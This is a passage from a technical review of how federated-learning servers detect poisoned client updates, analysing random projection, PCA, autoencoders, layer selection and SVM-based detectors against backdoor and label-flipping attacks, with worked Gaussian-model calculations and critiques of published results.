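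But such a profile can also go out of date. The typical cosine of the angle between two honest updates in the Gaussian model is

‖m‖² ÷ (‖m‖² + d)

If m is as long as the noise, the cosine is 0.5. If m shrinks to half that length while the noise stays the same, the cosine falls to 0.2, and honest updates no longer match the original profile. Edin and colleagues also saw the similarity between clients' updates fall from very high to much lower as they trained LeNet on IID data.

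The main directions of variation may change as well. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the ten steepest directions of the loss stayed largely the same over long periods of training, but the next ten changed quickly. In one of Edin and colleagues' tests, the server found the main directions of the clients' updates in one round, and clients used them to compress their updates in the next two. With this compression, LeNet took 86 rounds to reach 90% accuracy on non-IID digits, compared with 43 without it. Compression itself may cause some of the slowdown, because even up-to-date directions leave out part of each update. For ResNet-18, Edin and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to weak similarity between successive updates.

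Relearning the boundary often would keep it current, but doing so requires trusted updates from recent rounds, and an attacker can behave honestly while the server collects them. Che and colleagues describe an attacker who builds trust early in training and attacks only when the model is close to convergence.

### Does the attack lie in the same directions?

How much a low effective dimension helps detection depends on the direction of the attack. In the example, a shift in a random direction falls almost entirely outside the ten main directions, so a length of 21 is enough to detect it. But an attacker who knows the main directions can make a shift with a length of several hundred within them, and it will look like ordinary variation between clients.

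Some existing attacks exploit the variation among honest updates. Gangwal and colleagues tested their defence against the Min-Max attack, which makes the malicious update as extreme as possible while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the Gaussian model, this allows a noiseless shift of about 1,000. Anything that moves the most distant honest updates further apart, including non-IID data, can allow a larger shift. One version of the attack shifts each coordinate in proportion to its standard deviation among honest clients, so it makes the largest changes where those clients differ most.

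It is less clear whether an attacker can do enough damage in the main directions. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) repeated the measurements of Gur-Ari and colleagues, then restricted training to the steepest directions. The loss stopped falling, even though these directions contained most of the gradient. Training on only the small remainder of the gradient worked as well as ordinary training.

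They explain this with a loss that depends on two parameters:

½(1,000x² + y²)

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely along x, even though y accounts for most of the remaining loss. Random sampling of examples keeps moving x slightly away from zero, and the loss curves so steeply along x that each small error produces a large gradient. When Song and colleagues removed this sampling noise by computing every step from all the training data, the gradient no longer lay in the steepest directions.

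If client updates follow the same pattern, their main directions contain mostly noise, and useful learning happens elsewhere. An attacker who wants to teach the model something new, such as a backdoor, may then have to work outside the main directions, where detection is easier. An untargeted attacker has less need to leave them, because small changes along them can do more damage. In the two-parameter example, moving x from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 5, while the same change in y raises it by only 0.005. But honest training also corrects x much faster than y, so the attacker would have to keep moving it.

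Label flipping may be harder to separate from honest variation because, like non-IID data, it changes what the model learns about particular classes from a client's data. Xie and colleagues tested an attack in which one of five clients had 1 in 250 of its labels flipped. They detected the attacker after about 4.6 rounds on average when they measured only the part of each update outside the main directions, compared with about 8 when they measured the update's full length. At least part of the attack must therefore have been outside those directions. But all five clients had similarly distributed data, and the server had learned the main directions from 50 rounds without attacks. With non-IID clients, the main directions would also have to cover honest differences between classes, which could hide more of a label-flipping attack.

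## Which ways of reducing the dimension bring the separation back?

A server can reduce the dimension of each update before passing it to a detector. Whether this helps depends on how much of the attack the reduction keeps relative to the noise, and the server usually has to choose the reduction without knowing which directions contain the attack.

### How much of the attack must survive?

In the Gaussian model, the distance test and the two-class SVM with a weak shift both depend on the ratio ‖mu‖²/√d. Suppose a reduction keeps only k directions, at right angles to one another, and these contain a share s of the squared length of mu. The ratio becomes s‖mu‖²/√k, so the reduction multiplies the signal by

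s × √(d/k)

Going from 1,000,000 dimensions to 10,000 therefore helps only if the reduction keeps more than 10% of mu's squared length, and going down to 1,000 helps only if it keeps more than about 3%. The table applies this condition to a shift of 30 and a distance test in which the server knows m.

| What the server keeps | Dimensions left | Share of mu's squared length kept | Signal, in standard deviations |
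|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.64 |
| A random projection | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| One layer, with the attack spread evenly over the network | 10,000 | 1% | 0.06 |
| One layer, with the whole attack inside it | 10,000 | 100% | 6.4 |

### Random projection

A random projection multiplies every update by the same matrix P, which has k rows and d columns of random numbers, for example normal draws with variance 1/k. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that k can be surprisingly small. In the usual modern form of their lemma, if k is at least a constant times log n/ε², then with high probability

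(1 − ε)‖u − u′‖² ≤ ‖Pu − Pu′‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − u′‖²

for every pair among n points. The original dimension d does not appear in the condition. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, add that inner products survive too, with an error of at most ε times the product of the two vectors' lengths. An SVM trained on the projected updates therefore receives nearly the same inputs as before.

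The projection does not preserve distances accurately enough to keep the separation. A shift of 30 adds 900 to a squared distance from m of about 1,000,000, a change of 0.09%. To preserve distances that accurately, k would have to be a constant times 1/0.0009², or about 1.2 million, which is more than the original dimension. With k = 1,000, the projection typically changes a squared distance by about 4.5%, and the signal in the distance test falls from 0.64 to 0.02 standard deviations. For a two-class SVM with 25 updates of each kind, accuracy falls from 94% to about 52%.

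Projection does less damage when updates vary mainly in a few directions. In the earlier example with 90% of the variance in ten directions, projecting to 1,000 dimensions increases the spread of honest updates' squared distances by less than 1%. But it doesn't improve the distance test, which still requires a shift of about 1,100.

What projection does save is computation. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* projects the updates, runs a distance-based rule such as Krum on the short vectors to get a weight for each client, and uses those weights to average the original updates. Its guarantee needs

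k ≥ (18/ε²) × (n + 2 ln(2/δ))

where δ is the probability of failure. The price is a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) in the bound on the squared error that attackers can cause. The experiments used k = 4,096 and fifty clients. For a 1% chance of failure in a given round, those numbers give ε of about 0.52, so the bound roughly triples.

The measured loss of accuracy was usually smaller. With Krum, projection raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, by up to ten percentage points. Bulyan lost up to seven points when 30% of the clients were malicious. Wherever the original rule failed to converge under an attack, the projected version also failed, as expected if projection preserves a rule's decisions without improving them.

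Projection also rules out some defences. A shift of 10 in a single coordinate is easy to detect by checking each coordinate separately, but P mixes all the coordinates together. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* therefore excludes the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean from its method.

Shestakov and colleagues have clients compress their own updates to save communication. They compared random projections with sampling half of the coordinates. On gradients from ResNet-18, sampling distorted inner products by an average of 20% of the product of the vectors' lengths, compared with 0.9% for their Gaussian projection. On random matrices, sampling was about four times more accurate than the projection, but both errors were below 0.1%. Sampling fails when a few coordinates account for much of a vector's length, because it may miss them.

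This difference affected their defence, which weights each client by how well its update agrees with a trusted gradient. They trained on small colour photographs with six of the ten clients flipping labels, and compressed updates to a tenth of their size. The model reached 83.8% accuracy with the Gaussian projection and 54.6% with sampled coordinates. Plain averaging with the same projection reached only 24.7%, so the detection came from the comparison with the trusted gradient, which the projection only preserved. Against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, again with 60% of clients malicious, the defence reached 53.9% with updates compressed to half their size, while the best uncompressed defence tested reached 90.3%.

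Random projection can also make private protocols more efficient. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) uses it to measure the lengths of masked updates and their cosine similarity to a reference.

An attacker who knows P in advance can choose a shift that P maps to zero. With k = 1,000, P maps 999,000 of the million dimensions to zero, so almost any shift needs only a tiny adjustment to go undetected after projection. A server that receives full updates can prevent this by drawing P after they arrive. Clients that compress their own updates must know P beforehand, but the server then applies only what it can reconstruct from the compressed vector, so the part of an update that P removes cannot affect the model.

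### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses directions by looking at the data. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average of the n updates from each update.
2. Find the direction in which the results vary most. This is the first principal component.
3. Among the directions at right angles to it, find the one with the most variance, and continue until there are q components.
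4. Replace each update with its q positions along these components.

The server can compute PCA from the 50 × 50 table of inner products between updates. Fifty updates have at most 49 principal components, and keeping all 49 preserves every distance between the updates. PCA therefore removes noise only when the server drops most of the components, and dropping them helps only if the attack lies in the components it keeps.

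Statisticians study when this happens using the spiked covariance model, in which the noise has variance 1 in every direction and a signal adds variance β in one of them. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the standard result for n points in d dimensions, when both numbers are large. The first component carries information about the signal's direction only if

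β > √(d/n)

Below this threshold, the component is asymptotically at right angles to the signal. *Sparse PCA* (2024) calls this change the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates it with added variances of 1.5 and 0.5 for 1,000 points in 500 dimensions, where the threshold is 0.71.

For fifty updates with a million coordinates, the threshold is 141. As in spectral filtering, a share p of malicious clients with the same shift adds a variance of p(1 − p)‖mu‖² in its direction. With 20% attackers the condition is

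0.16 × ‖mu‖² > 141, or ‖mu‖ > 30

With five attackers instead of ten, the shift must exceed 40, and with only one it must exceed 85. These thresholds are approximate for as few as fifty updates. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that with fixed n and d, the probability of losing the signal's direction rises gradually, without a sharp cut-off.

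Above the threshold, PCA soon becomes much better than measuring distances. The squared cosine of the angle between the first component and mu is about

(1 − d/(nβ²)) ÷ (1 + d/(nβ))

At a shift of 40, β is 256 and the cosine is about 0.094. The component is still 85 degrees from mu, but the average malicious and benign updates are about 3.7 standard deviations apart along it (40 × 0.094).

| Shift, with ten attackers in fifty | Gap in the distance test with m known | Gap along the first component |
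|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | no useful signal |
| 30 | 0.6 | at the threshold |
| 40 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 6.5 |

PCA can restore the separation without using labels or knowing m because the attackers' updates all move in the same direction. A distance test doesn't use this shared direction.

These figures depend on honest updates varying equally in all directions. PCA ranks directions by variance, and the largest variance may not come from an attack. If honest updates have a variance of 90,000 in each of ten directions, as in the earlier example, those directions fill the first ten components. Ten attackers outside those directions would need a shift of about 750 to match that variance.

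The threshold also applies only if malicious updates are as noisy as honest ones. Suppose the ten attackers send identical updates with a shift of 300 and no noise. The difference between the two groups then contributes about 920,000 to the total squared variation, while each direction of honest noise contributes about 1,000,000. The attack appears in the leading components only when the shift reaches about 320. A plot of the first two components would therefore miss these updates, although a check for duplicates would catch them.

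When an attack is confined to a few coordinates, the server can also reduce the dimension by first selecting the coordinates with unusually high variance. According to *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (2013), this works with about s² log d data points if s coordinates carry the signal, and searching every possible set of coordinates reduces that to about s log d. Ignoring constants, with a million coordinates and fifty updates, s can be at most one or two when selecting by variance and three when searching every set. Changes much larger than the noise are easier to find.

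### PCA on client updates

Tolpegin and colleagues proposed one of the early PCA defences against label flipping. The server takes from each update only the parameters that feed the output for the suspected class. It pools these short vectors over many rounds, rescales each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, and plots the first two components. If the attacked class is unknown, the server repeats the procedure for every class.

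On photographs and on pictures of clothing, with between 2% and 20% of clients malicious, the plots showed malicious and honest updates in different clusters. But most of the reduction took place before PCA, by keeping only the parameters of one output. In the photograph network, one output has about 130 parameters, and 190 rounds with five clients each supplied about 950 vectors. The ratio d/n was about 0.14, compared with 20,000 in the worked example, which lowers the threshold for β from 141 to 0.37. In the Gaussian model with 20% attackers, a shift of about 1.5 would be enough to reach that threshold. The clients also had similarly distributed data. If some clients had photographed more dogs than others, their updates would differ in exactly the parameters that this method examines.

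*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) follows the same plan within a single round. It takes the last layer of each update, reduces it to two components and splits the clients into two clusters. It treats the cluster whose members are more alike as suspicious, on the grounds that attackers share a goal while honest clients have varied data. It also compares each client's update with that client's past ones, and reverses the server's step in coordinates where the accepted updates disagree in sign.

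The backdoor tests used 20 clients, half of whom took part in each round. When 30% of clients were malicious, the method reduced the backdoor's success rate to 3.6% on pictures of clothing and 4.1% on photographs, compared with 100% and 77.5% under plain averaging.

It is less clear how much of this is due to PCA. With 10% of clients malicious, the clustering step alone reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.0% on clothing images and 4.6% on photographs, while the sign rule alone, which doesn't use PCA, reduced it to 1.3% and 4.7%. Non-IID data weakened the full defence, and with 30% malicious clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, the backdoor worked 20% of the time on clothing images. Tabassum and Wu also tried an attack with added noise and several triggers, and the defence remained effective. An attacker facing a rule based on similarity would naturally try to make malicious updates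 less alike, but adding random noise is a crude way to do it.

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) learns the components from the server's past aggregates instead of the current updates, which makes the components harder for attackers to influence within a round. The server runs a version of Krum on the reduced updates, then rejects any update with too large a residual, the part that lies outside the learned components. The test used photographs, very uneven data and two attackers. Averaged over all rounds and attacks, accuracy was 46.4%, against 26.4% for ordinary Krum. But Multi-Krum, which uses no PCA, reached 50.4%, so the gain over Krum may come from averaging several updates instead of picking one.

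Under label flipping, the method averaged 39.0% and the geometric median 57.1%. Tripathi and colleagues attribute this to malicious updates that lie within the learned directions and so leave little residual. Even without an attack, the method averaged 44.5% and the geometric median 57.8%, which may be partly because of how the method sets its threshold. It uses the residuals of past aggregates, including those from which it learned the directions. The aggregates used for learning will have small residuals, for the same reason that a one-class ball fits its own training points too tightly. In the Gaussian model, practically every new honest update would exceed a threshold set this way.

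### Divide and conquer

In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed divide-and-conquer (DnC), a defence that needs less computation. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the server samples a subset of the coordinates, finds the direction of greatest variance among them, and removes the outliers along that direction in one pass. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that DnC's running time is proportional to nd, while comparing all clients in pairs takes time proportional to n²d.

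Sampling coordinates saves time but discards signal. If an attack is spread evenly, 10,000 sampled coordinates contain 1% of its squared length. With ten attackers in fifty, the shift needed to cross the PCA threshold rises from 30 to about 94. If the attack is confined to one coordinate, a sample of that size has a 1% chance of including it, though the attack is much easier to detect when it does. Drawing a new sample each round keeps attackers from knowing which coordinates are safe to change.

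DnC's single pass is a separate weakness. Choudhary and colleagues point out that DnC can remove only malicious updates that line up with the direction it has found, so it may remove only some of them when attackers use several directions. The spectral filters described earlier recompute the direction after each removal. For example, Liu and colleagues keep removing updates until fewer than a set number of eigenvalues exceed a threshold.

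### Selecting layers

Keeping one layer is the simplest reduction, and the table at the start of this section shows how much the result depends on which layer is kept. It makes sense to keep the last layer when the attack targets particular classes, since its parameters connect directly to the class scores. In their work on FLTracer, Zhang and colleagues give another reason to examine layers separately. Early layers have larger update values than deep ones, so they can hide an anomaly in a deep layer when the full vector is used. FLTracer therefore treats the classification layer as a separate feature.

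An attacker who knows that the server examines only the last layer can leave that layer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues built such an attack, which implants a backdoor by changing only the layers that extract features from the input. FLTracer also examines those layers, along with the signs of all the coordinates and each client's rank in every coordinate. Examining more of the network prevents this evasion, but each additional test can flag honest updates. If four independent tests each flag 5% of honest updates and the server rejects any update that fails a test, it rejects about 19% of honest updates.

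Labels can guide the choice of layers or coordinates, as in supervised PCA, but the server then needs examples of attacks.

### Autoencoders

A server can train an autoencoder on updates, then pass each update's short code to a detector or use its reconstruction error as an anomaly score. *SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network trained on benign updates learns their structure, so an update that departs from it should have a high reconstruction error.

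The best autoencoder with only linear layers keeps the same directions as PCA. Nonlinear layers can also follow curved patterns, but they need enough data to learn them, and the Gaussian model has no pattern to learn. A linear autoencoder with fifty features can reconstruct fifty training updates perfectly, but it discards almost all of a new benign update's noise vector, leaving an error of about 1,000. A malicious update with a shift of 30 has nearly the same error. An autoencoder therefore needs either many more benign updates than one round supplies or a smaller input, such as the update to a single layer of the model.

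A detector that uses only the autoencoder's code misses whatever the network fails to encode, while one that uses only the reconstruction error misses attacks that the network reconstructs well. An attacker who can copy or approximate the autoencoder can look for harmful updates with low error.

### Summary statistics

A server can also describe an update by a few statistics, such as the mean, standard deviation and maximum of its coordinates. Each is sensitive to a different kind of attack. In the Gaussian model, the mean of a million noise values has a standard deviation of 0.001. If an attack adds 0.03 to every coordinate, a shift of length 30, the mean moves by 30 standard deviations. If the attack instead adds 0.03 to half of the coordinates and subtracts it from the other half, the shift has the same length but the mean doesn't move.

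Statistics of this kind ignore the position of each value. Shuffling the coordinates of an honest update would leave every statistic unchanged but make the update useless for training. An attacker who knows which statistics are used can adjust an update until they look normal, because matching a few dozen statistics still leaves a great deal of freedom in choosing a million coordinates.

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to gradients. It runs each submitted model on public images and records nine statistics of the gradient for each batch. Five summaries of each statistic across batches give 45 numbers per client. An isolation forest then flags unusual clients by looking for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The forest needs only benign examples, which *FIDELIS* generates by simulating honest training on public data.

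They tested the detector on pictures of cats and dogs with 50 to 150 clients, a quarter of whom had relabelled dogs as cats in 35% of their data. After the first few epochs, it generally caught 95% to 100% of malicious updates, but its F1 score, which also reflects false alarms, was only about 70% to 75%. These figures imply that around four in ten flagged clients were honest, so the detector rejected roughly a fifth to a quarter of all honest clients. The final model classified more than 98% of images correctly even when up to 35% of clients were malicious, perhaps because, with two classes and many similar clients, the remaining data was enough.

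### Testing what an update does

The remaining option is to apply each update to a copy of the model and measure how the copy behaves on test inputs. The server might record the overall loss or the accuracy on each class.

For small updates, the change in loss is approximately the inner product of the update with the loss gradient. A behavioural test therefore projects the update onto a single direction, as one row of a random projection does, but the server chooses a direction in which changes are harmful. If the attack lies along that direction, a shift of 3 is enough, as it is for a server that knows the direction of mu. The trusted gradient in the defence by Shestakov and colleagues works in the same way.

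Kavuri and colleagues combine this with PCA. Their server reduces each update to five components, clusters the reduced updates, and measures each client's loss on a separate dataset. They tested the method on handwritten digits with 20 clients, similarly distributed data and only three rounds. With 48% of the clients malicious, accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 84.4% for plain averaging. With 30% malicious, the difference was 0.4 percentage points. Their trust score rises with the size of a client's gradient, which could favour an attacker who sends an oversized update.

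A behavioural test needs suitable data, and it can penalise honest clients whose data differ from the test set. For example, an update that teaches the model a rare class may slightly raise the loss on common ones. The test also misses any effect that its inputs don't reveal, so if the test images lack the backdoor's trigger, a backdoored update may look the same as an honest one.

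## How have support vector detectors performed in tests?

Five published detectors based on SVMs or SVDD all report good results, but none fits an SVM directly to full updates. Two run each client's model on test inputs and classify its behaviour. The other three compress the parameters before drawing a boundary. Their results therefore show how support vector methods perform after another step has reduced the dimension. Most of the tests were small simulations with attacks that are easy to detect.

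### Classifying how a client's model behaves

The oldest of the five, *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022), assumes that the server or a trusted third party holds a clean public dataset with examples of every class. The server trains a reference model on part of this dataset. For each example, it then joins the input, the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer and the model's class score into one vector. A one-class SVM learns the region where these vectors fall and never receives the model's parameters.

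To check a client, the server loads the client's parameters into the same network and runs it on held-out public examples. The share of the resulting vectors that the SVM rejects is the client's poison rate. The server discards the update if this rate exceeds

threshold = h_test + |h_test − h_train|

where h_train and h_test are the rejection rates for the reference model on its training data and on held-out data. The second term allows for the gap between training points and new points, the same gap that ruins a one-class boundary around fifty full updates. Here it was only ten percentage points, partly because each training point is an example and not a client, so the SVM can learn from thousands of them.

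Raza and colleagues tested the detector on heartbeat recordings with five classes and on sensor readings of 14 human activities. One of the three clients was malicious, and each honest client had 40% to 50% fewer examples of one class. The attacker corrupted the data in four ways and altered the parameters in four ways.

| Task | Threshold | Poison rate of honest clients | Attacker with altered data | Attacker with altered parameters |
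|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 25% | 9.7–22.1% | 47.7–100% | 96.1–100% |
| Activities | 30% | 10.0–23.5% | 81.2–100% | 90.1–100% |

The detector caught the attacker every time and never rejected an honest client. The lowest malicious rate, 47.7%, came from swapping the labels of two heartbeat classes. If the five classes were equally common, and the SVM rejected every example from those two and the usual 13% of the rest, the rate would be 40% + 0.13 × 60%, or about 48%.

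Honest clients in the activity test had an average poison rate of 19%. An attack that changed the model's behaviour on only one of 14 equally common activities would raise this to about 25%, which is too low to reach the 30% threshold for detection. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold misses small attacks and that many colluding clients could combine these into a harmful one. A backdoor might hardly change the poison rate, because the public examples don't contain its trigger. None of the eight attacks tested was a backdoor.

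The second behavioural detector reduces each client to two numbers. In this design, by Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FedGuard*, the server sends every client a few clean, labelled images and requires clients to include them in training. A model trained honestly on an image should be confident about it, and most tampering lowers that confidence. The server compares each client's model with a reference model of its own on these images, using

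- the mean squared difference between the two models' class probabilities, and
- the mean absolute difference between their probabilities for the correct class.

If the reference model gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 on some image, an honest client's model might give 0.96 and an attacker's 0.30. The second feature would be 0.02 for the honest client and 0.68 for the attacker.

The server gets labelled training data for the SVM by training 100 shadow models that imitate clients. It trains some honestly and applies known attacks to the others. The SVM uses a Gaussian kernel and has fifty training points for every feature, whereas a server with fifty full updates has 20,000 coordinates for every training point.

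The main tests used 30 clients, of whom 10% to 90% were malicious, and mixed seven types of attack. The table compares the global model's accuracy when 27 of the 30 clients were malicious with the accuracy of plain averaging when none were. In the uneven split, the Dirichlet parameter was 0.01, so most clients had examples of very few classes.

| Data | FedGuard, even split | No attack, even split | FedGuard, uneven split | No attack, uneven split |
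|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.2% | 98.6% | 92.9% | 97.3% |
| Clothing | 87.9% | 90.0% | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Traffic signs | 97.8% | 99.9% | 87.3% | 99.2% |

In another test, seven of eight clients were malicious, each using a different attack. Over ten rounds, the server accepted none of the 70 malicious updates. A malicious majority doesn't weaken this detector because the server trains the SVM in advance and evaluates each client separately.

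The comparison with other defences is less convincing. The clean images made up 0.01% of each dataset, or about seven images for the digit dataset. FLTrust received the same number and reached only 26% accuracy on evenly split digits, but Cao and colleagues designed it for about 100 examples. On traffic signs, a simpler rule matched FedGuard when the data was split evenly and came within a percentage point when it was split unevenly. This rule keeps the updates that most reduce the loss on clean data, though it requires knowing the number of malicious clients.

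Jiang and colleagues also measure detection errors only by the share of malicious clients that the server accepts, so a server that rejected every client would get a perfect score. The final models' accuracy shows that this didn't happen, but it doesn't show how many honest clients the SVM rejected.

Attackers also receive the clean images. A malicious client could train honestly on them and put a backdoor in the rest of its data, which might keep both features close to normal. The tests included a backdoor attack, but Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the attackers trained honestly on the clean images.

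### Classifying the parameters themselves

*Low dimensional secure federated learning framework against poisoning attacks* (Erdol, Üstübioğlu and colleagues, 2024) combines dimension reduction with a one-class SVM that removes malicious clients, and reports better results than existing defences on three datasets. Reducing the dimension first avoids the case in which every update lies on the boundary. But if the server fits the SVM to the same updates it has to judge, the SVM's nu parameter largely determines how many clients are removed.

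Zhang and colleagues' Deep SVDD detector learns its own features of benign model parameters and relies on a root dataset, a set of clean examples held by the server. They compared it with five established defences on images of digits, clothing and small photographs. They report that it worked very well against targeted and untargeted attacks, even when more than half of the clients were malicious and the data were strongly non-IID.

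The detector also remained effective when the root dataset was similar but not identical to the clients' data. A raw distance threshold is very sensitive to such differences, so the learned features must have been less sensitive to them, at least on these three datasets.

The most detailed test of an SVM on model parameters is in *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates* (Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues, 2026). Clients use homomorphic encryption, which lets the server compute on each update separately without decrypting it. The server computes an encrypted SVM score for each one, turns the score into a weight close to 1 for honest updates and close to 0 for malicious ones, and averages the weighted updates.

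The labels come from simulated training, with 25 runs of 50 epochs for each attack. Each epoch produced an honest update and a malicious one, both computed from the same starting parameters. This gives 1,250 pairs, or 2,500 labelled updates, per attack.

They then looked for the best filter for each attack. They tried different layers of the network, reduced each layer's update to 8 or 64 dimensions with supervised PCA, and fitted SVMs with polynomial kernels of degree one to four. The table lists the filters they chose. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.

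| Attack | Data | Layer | Dimensions | Kernel | Support vectors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Traffic signs | First convolutional | 8 | Linear | 48 | 90.3% |
| Label flipping | Income records | Third hidden | 64 | Quadratic | 76 | 91.5% |
| Gradient ascent | Small photographs | Last | 8 | Linear | 27 | 94.1% |
| Label shuffling | Handwriting | Second convolutional | 8 | Linear | 55 | 89.2% |

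(In gradient ascent, the attacker reverses the training steps so that they increase the model's error.)

The filters were also tested in full training runs of 50 rounds with ten clients, half of them malicious. Without a filter, the backdoor worked almost every time. With the filter, it worked less than 25% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary traffic signs was about 5% lower than in runs without attackers. The label-shuffling filter was the worst at separating malicious clients from benign ones, and it left accuracy about 10% lower than in runs without attackers.

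One filter can also cover two attacks, though it isn't clear how well. Bendoukha and colleagues trained a single SVM on gradient ascent and label shuffling together. They report F1 scores of 92.4% and 93.7% for the two attacks in their text, but 88.4% and 86.1% in their table. The combined filter is about as good as two separate ones if the text is right, and three to six points worse if the table is right. In a training run with three attackers of each kind and four honest clients, it brought accuracy back towards the level without attackers.

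In a further test, Bendoukha and colleagues applied the existing filters to simulated updates under differential privacy, in which clients shorten long gradients and add random noise so that the model reveals little about any one person's data. They tested 100 updates at each of three privacy levels. Weak and moderate privacy made little difference, but strong privacy made honest and malicious updates much harder to separate.

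### What does supervised PCA contribute?

Ordinary PCA keeps the directions in which updates vary most, whatever their labels. Supervised PCA, which Barshan and colleagues introduced in 2011, looks for directions related to the labels. After subtracting the overall average from every update, it finds the vector v of length 1 that maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ(v·uᵢ)(v·uⱼ)

where Lᵢⱼ is 1 if updates i and j have the same label and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the n updates are malicious, and let D be the difference between the two group averages. After the subtraction, one group averages D/2 and the other −D/2, so the sum equals

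n²(v·D)² ÷ 8

This criterion is largest when v points along D, so the first supervised component is the line joining the two group averages. Every direction at right angles to D scores zero, so with two labels the criterion determines only one component. Bendoukha and colleagues keep 8 or 64 components, which they describe as high in variance and correlated with the labels, so they must choose the others by some additional rule.

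In the Gaussian model, when coordinates far outnumber updates, an SVM also finds the direction of the line between the averages. Supervised PCA on fifty full updates would therefore be as unreliable as an SVM.

A detector does much better when trained on one small layer and thousands of labelled updates. In standard versions of three of the networks, the chosen layers have about 650 to 2,400 parameters, so there are at least as many labelled updates as parameters. For example, the first layer of the standard traffic-sign network (VGG11) has 1,728 weights. In the Gaussian model with that many coordinates and 1,250 updates of each kind, classifying along D is about 91% accurate at a shift of 3. Classifying along the true direction would give 93%, while an SVM trained on fifty full updates gets only 51%.

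Bendoukha and colleagues illustrate the benefit of supervised PCA with a plot of backdoor updates. Along the first component, the honest and malicious clusters are about 2 apart with ordinary PCA and more than 200 apart with supervised PCA. The larger gap alone is weak evidence of better separation, because its size depends on how each method scales its components and must be compared with the spread inside each cluster. The number of support vectors fell only from 53 to 38. If the plot shows the same updates that were used to determine the projection, part of the gap may also be due to data piling.

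The support-vector counts give another reason to suspect overfitting. By the leave-one-out argument, 27 to 76 support vectors among 2,500 training updates would cap the expected error at 1% to 3%. F1 scores of 89% to 94% imply errors of roughly 6% to 11% if the two classes are equally common. The bound assumes a fixed projection, so a projection that fits its training updates too closely could explain the difference. The difference could also arise if the SVMs were trained on only some of the 2,500 updates.

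### Do SVMs suit high-dimensional updates?

Bendoukha and colleagues give "robustness to high-dimensional data" as their first reason for choosing SVMs. They argue that SVMs handle such data efficiently and can find an optimal hyperplane between genuine and malicious updates. But when coordinates outnumber updates, an SVM can find a separating hyperplane even if the labels are random.

The two papers they cite for the claim are more cautious. Nakayama and colleagues call SVMs effective for high-dimensional data in their introduction, but then prove that SVMs are "very biased" when such data come with few samples. They advise against using an uncorrected SVM when this bias is larger than the squared distance between the group means. In one simulation with groups of 5 and 25 points, the error on the smaller group approached 100% as the number of coordinates grew to 4,096. Hsu and colleagues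 say that an SVM can generalise well when every training point is a support vector, but they do not guarantee it.

The design of the filters doesn't support the claim either. Bendoukha and colleagues reduce the updates specifically to deal with high dimensionality, and they say that using one layer maintains or even improves predictive performance. But they give no result for full updates to compare it with. This omission doesn't suggest that full updates did badly, because the researchers also had a practical reason to avoid them. Calculating with encrypted numbers is slow, and even for a single layer, the projection took about four of the six or seven seconds that each linear filter needed.

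Their search over filters can't isolate the effect of dimension. It compared only 8 and 64 dimensions and varied the layer and kernel as well. It also ranked filters by

F1 ÷ (dimensions × kernel degree × P × support vectors)

where P accounts for parallel computation. This score rewards low cost so strongly that, other things being equal, an 8-dimensional filter with an F1 of 50% beats a perfect 64-dimensional one by a factor of four.

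Searches of online preprints found no test of an SVM on full client updates, and none that varied only the dimension. A direct test of the effect of dimension would keep the clients, attacks and labelled updates the same and change only the number of coordinates the SVM receives.

The result of such a test is hard to predict, because simulation can supply many more labels than one round of training. In the Gaussian model, an SVM trained on 2,500 labelled updates with a million coordinates needs a shift of about 11 to reach 94% accuracy, compared with 30 when it is trained on fifty. Classifying along D in a layer of 1,728 coordinates needs a shift of about 3.5 inside that layer to reach the same accuracy. Keeping only the layer therefore helps if the layer contains more than about 9% of the attack's squared length, and hurts otherwise.

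### How demanding were the tests?

| Study | Detector and input | Training data | Clients | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | One-class SVM on inputs, activations and class scores | Clean public dataset | 3, one malicious | Caught all 16 attacks without rejecting honest clients |
| Erdol and colleagues | One-class SVM after dimension reduction | — | — | Better than existing defences on three datasets |
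| Zhang and colleagues | Deep SVDD on model parameters | Clean root dataset | More than half malicious | Effective against targeted, untargeted and adaptive attacks |
| Jiang and colleagues | SVM on two behavioural features | 100 simulated models and a few clean images | 30, up to 90% malicious | 84% to 98% model accuracy with 90% malicious |
| Bendoukha and colleagues | SVM on one layer reduced to 8 or 64 dimensions | About 2,500 simulated updates per attack | 10, half malicious | F1 of 89.2% to 94.1% |

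The tests used few clients. Even if sixteen detections out of sixteen were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. They were hardly independent in the tests by Raza and colleagues, which had one attacker and the same two honest clients on each task.

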